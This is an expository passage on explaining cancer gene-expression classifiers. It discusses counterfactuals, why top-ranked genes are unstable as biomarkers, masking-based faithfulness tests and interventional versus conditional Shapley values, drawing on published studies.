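A sparse counterfactual may also be impossible in a living cell. Genes G and H, from the example in the first section, share a regulator, so they rise and fall together. If the classifier uses only G, the smallest change is to lower G and leave H high, a combination that may not occur in any tissue. The training data contained no such sample, so the classifier's response to one is hard to interpret.

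A generative model can avoid this by lowering G and H together, along with anything else that usually changes with them. The resulting profile is more realistic, but it no longer shows which gene changed the classifier's answer. H is now part of the explanation even though the classifier ignores it. If many genes are co-regulated, the counterfactual might alter hundreds of values and be no easier to read than the original profile.

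The sparse counterfactual is more useful for understanding what the classifier computes, and the realistic one for understanding what a tumour in the other category would look like. An analyst can get some of the benefits of both by finding a realistic counterfactual first, then undoing its changes gene by gene to see which ones are needed to flip the prediction. The answer can depend on the order in which the analyst undoes the changes.

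### Many answers to one question

The two-gene patient has infinitely many counterfactuals with nearly the same total change. Some lower *a* more and others lower *b* more, and the classifier gives no reason to prefer either. With thousands of genes, there may be many equally short lists of genes to change that share no genes. An analyst who publishes only one list may give the impression that its genes are uniquely important.

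The usual reply is to show several different counterfactuals. If the same gene appears in all of them, the change in prediction probably depends on it. If no gene does, the classifier can reach the same answer in many ways, which a single ranking would hide. Showing several counterfactuals makes the explanation longer, and the analyst still has to decide how many to generate and how different they should be.

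Counterfactuals also vary with how the model is trained. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) found different counterfactual behaviour in classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Christodoulou and Sun (2026) found that counterfactuals for tabular data were highly sensitive to noisy or limited training data.

### Flipping the model and treating the patient

The most serious misunderstanding is to read a counterfactual as medical advice. The loan applicant who raises their salary to £50,000 will get the loan because the model makes the decision, whereas changing a classifier's output doesn't change the tumour. If a classifier relies on G, lowering G will change its output to "normal", but in the earlier example the cancer cells kept dividing without G and stopped only without H.

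This confusion arises easily because "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the study of causes. *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* summarises the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three steps for answering a causal "what if?" question, which require a model of what affects what. For G, an analyst would first use the patient's measurements to infer the background conditions, such as how active the shared regulator is. The analyst would then set G to its new value, cutting its link with the regulator but leaving everything else in place, and finally work out the consequences. H is still active, so the model predicts that the tumour will keep growing. Lowering the regulator instead would reduce the activity of both genes and stop the growth.

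An ordinary classifier contains no causal model. Despite its title, *Towards Personalized Treatment Plan* sets the causal approach aside because causal relationships are hard to infer from a dataset, and instead looks for changes that flip a classifier's prediction. Žigutytė and colleagues say that their altered images show what the classifier responds to and do not imply biological causality. Morpheus has the same problem, even though the university announcement calls it "causal AI". If T cells made neighbouring cells release a chemokine, that chemokine would be a good predictor of T cells, and the search might recommend adding more of it even if it attracted no T cells.

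Advocates can fairly argue that a counterfactual at least suggests an experiment. *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine* notes that, in theory, one could alter a real object to match the counterfactual and check whether its true category changes, although this is seldom possible with patients. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy* and *Spatial proteomics*, which both review the Morpheus work, similarly treat its predictions as hypotheses that need experimental validation.

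Some newer methods try to build causal structure into the model. *Estimation of single-cell and tissue perturbation effect in spatial transcriptomics* warns that most models of this kind could mistake correlation for causation. It presents *Celcomen*, a model that learns how genes influence one another within and between cells, then predicts how a tissue will change if one gene stops working. To test it, the researchers simulated the loss of *Tgfbr2* in lung tumours and compared the predicted changes in expression with those in real tumours that lacked the gene, using shuffled data as a control. Researchers could test a classifier's counterfactuals in the same way wherever the genes in question have already been switched off in experiments.

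## The case against reading top-ranked genes as biomarkers

Attribution methods and counterfactual searches both start from one trained classifier. Critics of gene lists object that many other classifiers would have predicted equally well, perhaps using different genes. If they are right, which genes top the list depends partly on arbitrary choices in building the model, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of the classifier doesn't show that those genes are behind the disease.

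### Two identical genes

Suppose that genes G and H from the earlier example, which share a regulator, have identical readings in every patient. Model 1 uses only G and predicts "tumour" when G is above 5, and model 2 applies the same rule to H alone. They make the same prediction for every patient, so no test of accuracy can separate them. Faithful explanations attribute model 1's predictions entirely to G and model 2's entirely to H, so the two explanations are both correct but have no gene in common.

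For any w from 0 to 1, a model that uses wG + (1 − w)H makes the same predictions, and G's share of the credit is w. The data are therefore consistent with any share for G from 0 to 100%, and the analyst sees whichever one training happened to produce.

Some versions of Shapley values also credit genes that are correlated with the genes a model uses. They would give G and H half the credit each in both models. The explanations would then agree, but they would no longer show which gene each model uses, and they still wouldn't show which gene drives the tumour.

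The number of equally predictive gene lists grows quickly with the length of the list. If a classifier needs 50 signals, and either of two genes can supply each one, about a million billion lists of 50 genes will predict equally well.

Real genes are never exactly interchangeable, so with enough patients, the more predictive of two nearly interchangeable genes should consistently rank higher. The critics therefore need evidence that the differences are too small to determine the ranking reliably in cohorts of realistic size. The classic evidence comes from studies of breast cancer.

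### Seventy genes, and seventy others

In 2002, van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose expression predicted whether a breast cancer would spread within five years. They had ranked genes by their correlation with the outcome in 78 patients. Other groups published lists for similar purposes, but these hardly overlapped. One list of 456 genes shared only 17 with a second, 231-gene list from van 't Veer's group. The groups had used different patients, laboratories and statistics, so the disagreement might have had a trivial cause.

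Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed these differences by applying van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's data. They had 96 patients and 5,852 genes, of which 1,234 were related to the outcome. After ranking the genes using 77 of the patients, they built one classifier from the top 70, another from the next 70, and so on down the list. Seven of the lower-ranked sets, including the genes ranked 701 to 770, predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did.

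Only 19 patients remained for testing, too few to detect a modest difference between classifiers, and with up to 83 gene sets to try, some could match the top 70 by luck. The evidence that the ranking is unstable is stronger. When the researchers repeatedly picked 77 of the 96 patients, any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, yet their top-70 lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. Drawing patients with replacement, which better imitates recruiting separate groups, reduced the overlap to 12.2. Random lists would share about 0.8, so the rankings contained real information, but most of the genes still changed from one list to another.

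The relevant genes had correlations with the outcome of 0.3 to 0.5, and with 77 patients each correlation was uncertain by about 0.1. Many genes fell within this narrow range, so small errors could move a gene hundreds of places in the ranking. Several well-known cancer genes ranked below the top 70, such as *EZH2* at 92 and *NRAS* at 260.

Ein-Dor and colleagues add that a larger cohort might not solve the problem. If a gene controls the spread of cancer in only one subgroup of patients, its correlation across all patients may be mediocre however large the cohort. They conclude that a short list of genes can be a reliable prognostic tool even if the genes on it are not especially important in the disease.

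### Random genes predict survival too

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested three gene sets, or signatures, with no obvious connection to cancer. The signatures reflected how blood cells respond to laughter after a meal, where on the body skin cells came from, and how social defeat affects the brains of mice. All three were significantly associated with survival in 295 women with breast cancer.

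They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Eleven of the signatures did worse than the median random set, and only about 40% did better than 95% of the random sets. The exact count is unclear because the abstract gives 28 failures and the main text 18 successes, which add up to 46, not 47. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival, as were 26% of single genes. In the 15-cancer benchmark, permutation importance found a similar share, 29 prognostic genes per 100, which suggests that a random baseline there could have been high too.

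The researchers traced the effect to proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. They started with PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy their DNA and whose gene is active in dividing tissue. Using data on 36 normal tissues, they identified the 131 genes whose expression most closely followed PCNA's, and took the median expression of these genes as a proliferation score. In the breast tumours, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with this score, so a random set of 100 genes contains about 58 that reflect proliferation, most of them weakly. When a program summarises the set in one number, the shared signal adds up while the noise in individual genes partly cancels, which is why larger sets predict better.

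Subtracting the effect of the proliferation score from every gene's expression removed nearly all the association with survival, for published and random signatures alike. Subtracting scores shuffled among the patients made no difference. Deleting the known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the proliferation signal, because so many other genes carry it. Venet and colleagues stress that this does not prove that proliferation drives the disease, and that a signature may be useful in the clinic whatever its genes do.

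*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* defends signatures with a biological basis. It objects that the three unrelated signatures were tested on a single cohort, and that the tests counted an association in either direction as a success, whereas a real signature predicts a specific direction. Requiring the right direction would halve both the number of random successes and the number expected by chance, so the excess would remain. Venet and colleagues did repeat their main comparison in a second cohort, where only about 30% of the published signatures beat the 5% threshold.

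The objection about effect size is stronger. The unrelated signatures had hazard ratios of 1.8 to 2.4, so patients in the high-risk group died at about twice the rate of the others. The published signatures had a median hazard ratio of 3.8 in the same cohort. Some published signatures may therefore contain information that random genes lack, but a small p-value is not enough to show it.

### Beyond breast cancer

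Later work found the same effect in some other cancers. *Association between expression of random gene sets and survival* (Shimoni, 2018) tested random sets of 64 genes in 34 TCGA datasets. In 17 of them, the sets predicted survival more often than expected by chance. The sets predicted survival 82% of the time in the most common kidney cancer, 21% in breast cancer and 4% in ovarian cancer, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

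Adjusting for proliferation brought only two of the 17 datasets to chance level. Shimoni suggests that hidden subtypes may explain many of the others. If a dataset mixes two diseases that differ in thousands of genes and in survival, almost any set of genes will separate them. When the data pooled glioblastoma with the less aggressive lower-grade glioma, 99% of random sets predicted survival, compared with 7% for glioblastoma alone. But 80% of random sets predicted survival in lower-grade glioma alone, so pooling was not the only cause.

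*Limitations of Explainability for Established Prognostic Biomarkers of Prostate Cancer* examined 32 published signatures, using a procedure from *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer*. The researchers removed every gene biologically similar to the published signatures, then drew random sets from the rest. For each signature, they found at least one random set that predicted the course of the disease as well or better. This doesn't show that a typical random set would do as well, because they needed only one match among many draws. It does show that a gene set can predict well without sharing the biology that researchers read into a signature.

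Classifiers that separate tumours from normal tissue have the same problem. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, trained 10,000 logistic regression models on TCGA data, using 100 divisions of the patients and 100 strengths of the penalty that keeps a model's weights small. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highly. *HMGCS2* was among the top 50 genes of the strongly penalised models in 73 of the 100 divisions, and never among those of the weakly penalised ones. *CCK* was in the top 50 of the strongly penalised models in 2 divisions and of the weakly penalised ones in 87. The patients were the same within each division, so the difference came from the penalty strength, which few readers of a gene list would think to ask about.

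Researchers often average explanations over several settings to get a more dependable list of genes. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers doing this, and for 43 of them the averaged list combined genes from the two kinds of model more fully than any single model they had trained, so it did not explain any actual classifier.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018) goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that researchers should give up explaining black boxes and use models that are interpretable by design, such as a short list of if-then rules or a score that adds up a few whole-number points. She reasons that an explanation cannot match a black box everywhere, because a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user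 may not know which.

Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least on data with meaningful features. Results on gene expression are mixed. Deep networks performed better in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. But in *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues used a logistic regression with only 99 non-zero weights to separate breast tumours from healthy tissue with 99.7% balanced accuracy.

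Having many equally good models even helps Rudin's case. She calls the set of all models with nearly the best accuracy the Rashomon set. If it is large and varied, it probably contains at least one simple model, which would help a hospital that wants a classifier its doctors can understand.

Rudin's point about fidelity applies best to methods such as LIME, which build an imitation of the classifier. A Shapley value or a checked counterfactual can accurately describe part of a model's behaviour without replacing the whole model. Poor fidelity was also not the problem with G and H, since Model 1 is as readable as a model can be and a reader still learns nothing about H from it.

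### Sparse models also choose arbitrarily

The usual way to get a readable model from thousands of genes is an L1 penalty. During training, the algorithm minimises

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where the w's are the weights of the genes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This drives most weights to exactly 0, so the model uses only a few genes and is called sparse. The L2 penalty, which Bensmail used, adds up the squares of the weights instead. Suppose that G and H are identical and need a combined weight of 1:

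| Weights of G and H | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | L2 penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalty is the same in every row, so the choice depends on details of the software. The L2 penalty is lowest for an even split, but it keeps every near-copy in the model, which may then have thousands of genes, too many to read through. If G and H differ slightly, L1 tends to keep whichever fits the training patients better, and replacing a few patients could reverse the choice.

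Łukaszuk and Krawczuk (2024), in *Importance of feature selection stability in the classifier evaluation*, measured how often this happens in seven gene expression datasets, each with 101 to 289 samples and 12,620 to 54,675 genes. For each dataset, they created training sets that differed by a fixed number of patients, from one to 20. They compared three kinds of L1-penalised model with random forests, which combine many decision trees, and tuned all four to select about the same number of genes, between 20 and 60 depending on the dataset.

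Their main measure extends the Kuncheva index, which corrects overlap for chance, to lists of different lengths. The table gives each classifier's average stability in its worst, middle and best dataset:

| Classifier | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| L1 support vector machine | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| L1 convex and piecewise linear model | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
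| Random forest | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

Replacing a single patient changed the selected genes but barely changed accuracy. For lists of 25 genes, a stability of 0.70 means that two lists share about 17 or 18 genes, and 0.23 means they share about six. Lists from separate groups of patients would probably agree less, as in the 15-cancer benchmark.

The results support the reply to Rudin, because even the most stable sparse model's selections were partly arbitrary. They also partly support Rudin, because the L1 models were considerably more stable than the random forests in every dataset.

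Gene selection is more stable with more patients, but it still depends on the modeller's settings. In *Tree Depth and Sample-Quality-Associated Features*, Chowdhury and Kamal (2026) used random forests, each trained on about 6,700 TCGA tumours, to select 500 genes. Forests that differed only in their random seed shared at least 450 of the 500 genes, on average. Forests whose trees were limited to five levels shared only about 270 with forests whose trees had no depth limit. In this case accuracy could guide the choice of depth, since small gene panels from the unlimited forests predicted cancer type better.

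Rudin accepts that a small change in the data may lead an algorithm to a completely different model, and she sees this as an opportunity for experts to choose the model that makes most sense to them. That is reasonable for someone building a classifier, but a biologist who chooses the model with the most familiar genes will learn little from seeing those genes in it.

Combining many good models into one doesn't necessarily help because, as Fisher notes, many combinations may be equally good. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) builds on Fisher's idea of reporting a range of importance across the good models. According to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), the method repeats the measurement on resampled data, which makes the results much more stable. For G and H, the range would run from no importance to full importance, which accurately reflects what the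 data can show. However, finding all the good models takes too much computation for most complex kinds of model.

### What the argument leaves standing

The argument shows that a classifier's top-ranked genes aren't necessarily the only ones that matter, and that a high rank doesn't prove that a gene causes the disease. The top-ranked genes may still be important. The tumour may be driven by G, H or neither, and a gene's absence from the list is no evidence against it.

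An explanation can still be useful if it correctly describes one model. If a laboratory's measurements of G become unreliable, model 1 will start making mistakes. A hospital that uses model 1 therefore needs to know that it depends on G, even though model 2 can do the same job without it. To test whether attribution methods reliably give correct descriptions, researchers mask genes and retrain models.

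Broader claims about a cancer's biology also replicate better than exact rankings. Angelakis (2026), in *REDE*, compared tumours with normal tissue from the same patients in nine cohorts, three each for pancreatic, breast and lung cancer, and ranked genes with an ordinary statistical test, not a classifier. For each cancer, the top 25 genes from the first cohort overlapped by 0% to 28% with the top 25 from the other two. But 86% to 99% of the genes that were significant in two cohorts changed in the same direction in both, and 52% to 89% of the affected pathways (groups of genes that work together) also replicated.

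The figure for direction covers only genes that both cohorts detected, so it is higher than it would be for a whole list. Still, a statement such as "cell-division genes are more active in these tumours" is more likely to hold in new patients than a ranking of 25 individual genes. Ein-Dor and colleagues recommend that anyone looking for a drug target search the whole list of genes related to survival. In the example, that would mean silencing both G and H in the laboratory, whichever one the classifier used.

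## Whether explanations describe what the classifier does

If an explanation identifies gene G as important to a classifier, a hospital using the classifier can watch for faulty readings of G, but this helps only if the classifier does depend on G. Anyone can check an explanation of a two-gene classifier by hand, but when the classifier uses 15,000 genes, researchers test the explanation by changing parts of a patient's data and recording how the output responds.

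### Keeping genes and masking them

A sufficiency test keeps the top-ranked genes at the patient's values and masks all the others, meaning it replaces them with reference values such as the cohort mean. If the prediction holds, the top genes were enough to produce it. A necessity test masks the top-ranked genes and keeps the others. If the prediction still holds, the top genes weren't necessary for it.

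Neither test has a natural cut-off for "top", so researchers mask the genes one after another and average the damage. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, present two scores of this kind as part of a software package for comparing explanation methods. Bontonou and colleagues, whose studies supply most of the evidence on gene expression, calculate both scores with one formula:

PG = (1/d) × Σ max(f(x) − f(zₘ), 0) / f(x)

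Here d is the number of genes, zₘ is the patient's sample with m genes masked, f is the output for the patient's true category, and the sum runs from m = 1 to m = d. Masking genes starting with the lowest-ranked gives the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU), which should be low. Starting with the highest-ranked gives the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which should be high.

Suppose a classifier reads ten genes and outputs 1 as long as at least one of three genes keeps the patient's value, and 0 otherwise. A perfect explanation ranks those three at the top. If the analyst masks from the bottom, the output stays at 1 until the last gene goes, so PGU is 1/10. If the analyst masks from the top, the output survives the loss of two genes and fails at the third. That leaves eight steps out of ten with an error of 1, so PGI is 0.8. Another classifier might output 1 only if all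 three genes keep their values:

| Classifier | PGU | Genes that must stay | PGI | Genes that can go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three is enough | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2 |
| All three are necessary | 0.3 | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |

The number of genes that must stay is PGU × d, and the number that can go is (1 − PGI) × d.

The explanation is perfect in both rows, but PGI is lower in the first because that classifier uses more genes than it needs. A modest PGI can therefore result from a redundant classifier rather than a bad explanation. The score means little without a comparison, such as masking the same classifier's genes in random order. The conversion into gene counts assumes that the output collapses all at once. If it instead fell by a tenth with each gene masked, both scores would be 0.55, but no particular number of genes would mark the point of failure.

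### Fifty genes or several thousand

In *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models*, Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) ran these tests on 9,680 TCGA tumours of 33 types, with readings for 16,335 genes in each. Their models included a logistic regression, which adds up weighted gene readings and turns the sums into a probability for each cancer type, and a multilayer perceptron, a standard kind of neural network. They used integrated gradients to rank the genes separately for each patient, and masked a gene by setting its reading to the gene's average.

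For the logistic regression, the 49 top-ranked genes were sufficient to preserve a patient's prediction but not necessary, because the researchers would have had to mask the top 817 to damage it. Both counts come from rounded scores. The paper's more precise scores, 0.0035 and 0.9570, give 57 and 702.

Bontonou, Arbona and colleagues, in *Exploring Explainability and its Limits in Machine Learning in Gene Expression Models*, a conference poster from the same year, trained each model ten times on the same data. They also tested a global ranking, which averages the scores over patients and then applies one order of genes to everybody. They give gene counts for the perceptron, and their percentages for the logistic regression convert in the same way:

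| Model | Ranking | Genes that must stay | Genes that can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | each patient's own | about 114 | about 653 |
| Logistic regression | global | about 1,535 | about 10,879 |
| Multilayer perceptron | each patient's own | 784 | 637 |
| Multilayer perceptron | global | 2,810 | 6,697 |

The often-cited pattern, in which a small set of genes is enough for the prediction but the model also predicts well without them, fits the logistic regression better than the perceptron. With each patient's own ranking, the perceptron needed 784 genes, and masking 637 of them damaged the prediction. The figure of 6,697 comes from the perceptron with the global ranking, so it is little guide to how many genes matter for any one patient. The counts also vary between training runs. For the logistic regression, the share of genes that had to be kept averaged 0.7% with a standard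 deviation of 0.7 points, so "about 50 genes" is only a rough order of magnitude.

The patient-level rankings described the models much better than random rankings did. When Bontonou and colleagues masked each patient's genes from the highest-ranked down, the perceptron's probability for the correct cancer fell by an average of 96.1 percentage points across all stages of masking, compared with 23.2 points when they masked genes in random order.

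The sufficiency results slightly overstate how well the top genes support the prediction on their own. The poster ranks genes from the highest score to the lowest. Genes that count against the predicted cancer have negative scores, so the sufficiency test masks them first. Suppose a patient's supporting genes raise the raw score for breast cancer by 10 and her opposing genes lower it by 7, for a total of 3. Once the opposing genes are masked, supporting genes worth only 3 are enough to keep the raw score where it was.

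The global ranking did much worse, and for the logistic regression it did worse than a random order. Masking genes from the bottom of the global list upwards, which keeps the top genes longest, lowered the probability of the correct cancer by 9.4 points on average, while masking in random order lowered it by 3.1. This is likely because the model has to recognise 33 cancers, and the top of a list averaged over all of them may contain few genes for some types, whereas a large random selection contains some for every type. Bontonou and colleagues also found in the 2023 paper that ranking genes separately for each cancer gave a more informative set than ranking them over the whole dataset. With separate rankings, 50 to 100 genes gave the logistic regression good accuracy. About 800 genes picked at random did as well, even when the researchers excluded the 800 most important.

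The poster's breast cancer task shows why a random comparison is necessary. A logistic regression that separated breast tumours from healthy breast tissue had a PGI of 99.9%, but masking genes in random order still gave 88.8%.

### Three collections and five kinds of model

In *A comparative analysis of gene expression profiling*, the most extensive of the studies, Bontonou and colleagues combined TCGA data with healthy tissue from GTEx and childhood cancers from TARGET. They set five tasks, ranging from recognising 33 tumour types to distinguishing tumours from healthy tissue, with 9,470 samples in one class and 8,130 in the other. They used logistic regressions with an L1 or L2 penalty, perceptrons with one or two layers, graph neural networks that link genes with correlated expression, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees that correct one another's errors. They ranked genes globally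 by absolute integrated gradients scores for every model except XGBoost.

The number of genes that had to stay depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Breast tumour or healthy tissue (14,373 genes) | Five breast cancer subtypes (13,896 genes) |
|---|---|---|
| L1 logistic regression | about 70 | about 80 |
| Multilayer perceptron | about 1,400 | 3,300 to 3,800 |
| Graph neural network | about 2,700 | 3,300 to 3,800 |
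| L2 logistic regression | about 3,600 | 3,300 to 3,800 |

For the breast tumour task, the L1 model had 206 genes with non-zero weights, and about a third of them accounted for its predictions. The L2 model is just as simple but spreads its weights over thousands of genes, so no short list can describe it well. A paper that lists only the top 20 genes of such a model leaves out most of what determines the output, even if the 20 scores are accurate.

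The results of the necessity tests varied across models and tasks. Only the perceptron on the breast tumour task and the L1 logistic regression on the subtype task still made the same predictions when all the genes that had been sufficient were masked. In the other cases, masking a small proportion of the important genes was enough to change the predictions.

Two faithful explanations of the same model may rank genes differently, even when the model is a logistic regression whose weights can be read directly. Bontonou and colleagues found that ranking genes by the size of their weights gave a different order from ranking them by integrated gradients, especially with the L2 penalty. A gene's weight shows how strongly the model would respond to a change in that gene. Integrated gradients shows how much the gene contributed for a particular patient, with a score proportional to the weight multiplied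 by the patient's difference from the baseline. A gene with a weight of 2 and a difference of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while a gene with a weight of 0.5 and a difference of 2 contributes 1, so the second gene ranks higher by integrated gradients despite its smaller weight.

### Retraining on the listed genes

Masking leaves the classifier unchanged, but Bontonou and colleagues also trained new classifiers on selected genes. The ten top-ranked genes were enough to distinguish breast tumours from healthy tissue with every kind of model except the graph network, which needed 100. For the subtypes, 500 genes were enough for every kind of model.

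The lowest-ranked genes did nearly as well. A model trained on the bottom 100 also reached the best possible accuracy on the breast tumour task, and on the subtype task the gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked genes was small. Random selections fell in between. About 90% of all the genes differed significantly between breast tumours and healthy tissue, so almost any hundred of them could separate the two.

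The researchers then compared integrated gradients with two methods that don't use a classifier. Like edgeR, DESeq2 is a statistical program that finds genes whose expression differs between groups. Mutual information measures how much a gene's reading reduces the uncertainty about a sample's category. A perceptron trained on genes from either method did better than one trained on genes from the perceptron's own attribution list. Bontonou and colleagues suggest that a perceptron reaches almost perfect accuracy early in training, so it doesn't need the genes that differ most.

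This is a serious objection to using attribution to choose genes for a diagnostic test, since an older method that needs less computation chose better ones. It doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful. If a network relies on moderately useful genes, a faithful explanation has to list them, and a program that lists the most useful genes instead describes a different classifier. For the same reason, the retraining test on 20 genes by Withnell and colleagues supports the claim that DeepSHAP finds informative genes but doesn't show that their original network used them.

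The same distinction applies when gene rankings are compared with the t-statistic, a standard measure of how far apart two groups' averages are. On the breast tumour task, rankings from DESeq2, edgeR and mutual information had correlations of about 0.9 with the ranking by t-statistic, while those from logistic regression and the perceptron had correlations of about 0.45. When the graph network had to separate tumours of all kinds from healthy tissue, its top 100 genes had t-statistics much like those of randomly chosen genes. Bontonou and colleagues conclude that this casts serious doubt on the interpretability of the network's genes. However, the t-statistics alone cannot show whether integrated gradients failed on this network or correctly reported that it combined weak signals from many genes.

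### Simulated patients with known answers

Nobody knows every gene that separates real cancers, so Bontonou and colleagues simulated gene expression data. They adapted a model normally used to generate documents from topics. Each sample belongs to one of 33 classes, and in each class, 37 metabolic pathways are more active than usual. For every RNA molecule in a sample, the program draws a pathway and then one of that pathway's genes, so genes in the same pathway rise and fall together. This produced 9,900 samples with 15,000 genes. In the first version of the data, each class had its own pathways, while in the second, classes could share them.

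The researchers measured feature agreement, the share of a class's truly over-active genes that appear in an equally long list of top-ranked genes:

| Data | Logistic regression | Multilayer perceptron | After sharing scores among correlated genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pathways | 72% | 76% | 100% for both |
| Shared pathways | 43% | 45% | 96% and 100% |

All the models were at least 99.5% accurate. In the first version, 370 genes were over-active in each class, and the logistic regression's list for a single sample contained 266 of them.

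Integrated gradients has little room for error on a logistic regression, because each score is proportional to a known weight and a known reading. It missed more than a quarter of the expected genes, but those were genes that the model gave little weight or whose readings were unremarkable in that sample. The sufficiency score of 0.0007 supports this explanation, since it implies that about ten of the 15,000 genes were enough to preserve a prediction, and the model therefore did not need all 370.

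Agarwal and colleagues point out that an explanation can look wrong against the known answer because it correctly shows that the model relies on features correlated with the true ones. They avoid this in their simulations by making all the features independent, and they prove that any accurate model must then use the true features. Features in gene expression data are never all independent, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to cancer classifiers.

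Sharing each gene's score with its correlated genes removed nearly all the disagreement. The resulting list reflected the simulated biology better but described the model less exactly. The poster also reports almost 100% agreement for the global ranking without this sharing. That figure is less impressive if the comparison pools the informative genes of all 33 classes, because up to 12,210 of the 15,000 genes would then count as correct and a random list would agree on about 81%.

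### Samples that no tumour could produce

The masking tests have the same weakness as sparse counterfactuals, because they create combinations of readings that may not occur in any tissue. Readings for many genes vary with the rate of cell division, and if the analyst masks only one of these genes, its reading indicates slow division while all the others indicate fast division. When the output falls, the classifier may have lost information it relied on, or it may be responding erratically to strange input.

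The two-gene classifiers from earlier show how little the training data constrain a classifier's output in such cases. Suppose every healthy person has a = b = 0 and every tumour has a = b = 1. Then min(1, a + b), (a + b)/2 and a × b give identical outputs for every real patient. If an analyst masks a with its healthy value, the outputs for a tumour are 1, 0.5 and 0. By the necessity test, gene a is dispensable in the first classifier and indispensable in the last, but chance determines which of the three a training run produces, and testing on real patients would not distinguish them.

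Whether this matters depends on what the analyst wants to know. If a laboratory's reading for one gene fails while all the others are normal, the classifier will receive exactly this kind of sample, and the test predicts what will happen. The result is much harder to interpret if the analyst wants to know how the classifier treats ordinary patients. Permutation importance, which shuffles a gene's values between samples, has the same defect, which is why the 15-cancer benchmark advised against it.

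The result of a masking test also depends on the reference value. In the two-gene example, using the cohort mean as the baseline gave both genes a score of 0, and a masking test that used it would likewise find neither gene necessary. Bontonou and colleagues use the same reference sample for masking and for the baseline of integrated gradients. This makes the test coherent, because the explanation and the test concern the same difference, but it also gives integrated gradients an advantage over any method with a different baseline. A bad choice of reference would affect both the explanation and the test, and so would go unnoticed.

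Retraining a classifier without the masked genes avoids unrealistic samples, but it tests a new model instead of the original. Another solution is to fill in the masked genes with values that fit the remaining genes, as one version of Shapley values does.

### Two versions of the Shapley value

The Shapley formula needs the classifier's output when only some genes are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown genes from the whole cohort, regardless of the known genes' values. The conditional version, which Chen and colleagues call observational, fills them in from patients who share the known values.

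Suppose a classifier outputs the reading of gene G and doesn't use gene H. Both readings are measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.9. A patient has a reading of 2 for each gene.

| Genes known | Interventional output | Conditional output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| G | 2 | 2 |
| H | 0 | 1.8 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two versions differ only when H is known and G is not. The interventional version sets G to its cohort average, 0. The conditional version uses the average G among patients with H = 2. Assuming the readings follow a normal distribution, that average is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the expected output is 1.8.

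In the conditional version, H adds 1.8 to the output if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.9. G adds 2 if it comes first and 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1.1. In the interventional version, G gets 2 and H gets 0. Both pairs add up to 2, so both versions satisfy completeness.

The conditional scores are unfaithful by the masking test because they give H almost as much credit as G, even though changing H never changes the output. Defenders of the conditional version reply that H does help predict the classifier's output, and that the interventional version relies on running the classifier on "impossible data points", as Chen and colleagues summarise the objection.

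Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but conditional values still gave it a share of the credit, at the expense of the other features. This can help when developers deliberately exclude a sensitive characteristic such as ethnicity, because conditional values can show that the model still depends on it indirectly through correlated features. But a reader would be wrong to take the scores as a list of what the model uses. For most uses of explanation, they recommend crediting only the features the model uses. When the aim is to find genes for further experiments, they recommend spreading the credit across correlated features.

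The conditional version is difficult to calculate with thousands of genes. In the survey example, the researchers had data from 25,535 people to estimate how five features vary together. A TCGA cohort has a few hundred patients and almost 200 million pairs of genes. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but approximated them with interventional ones, and programs such as DeepSHAP also ignore correlations between features when they substitute baseline values. Most published SHAP scores for cancer classifiers are therefore calculated using samples that no tumour could produce.

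Changing the model is sometimes easier than changing the explanation. Chen and colleagues replaced their L1 model of drug response with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 penalties. The elastic net spread its weights across correlated genes, so the interventional version could assign importance to those genes while still describing what the model computed.

### BenchXAI

The Bontonou studies examine one attribution method closely, while BenchXAI, which Metsch developed with Anne-Christin Hauschild, compares many. In *Advancing Explainable AI in Medicine*, Metsch (2025) describes it as a framework for testing explanation methods on clinical records, medical images and signals, and biomolecular measurements. Zuo and colleagues cite it as a benchmark on breast cancer subtypes.

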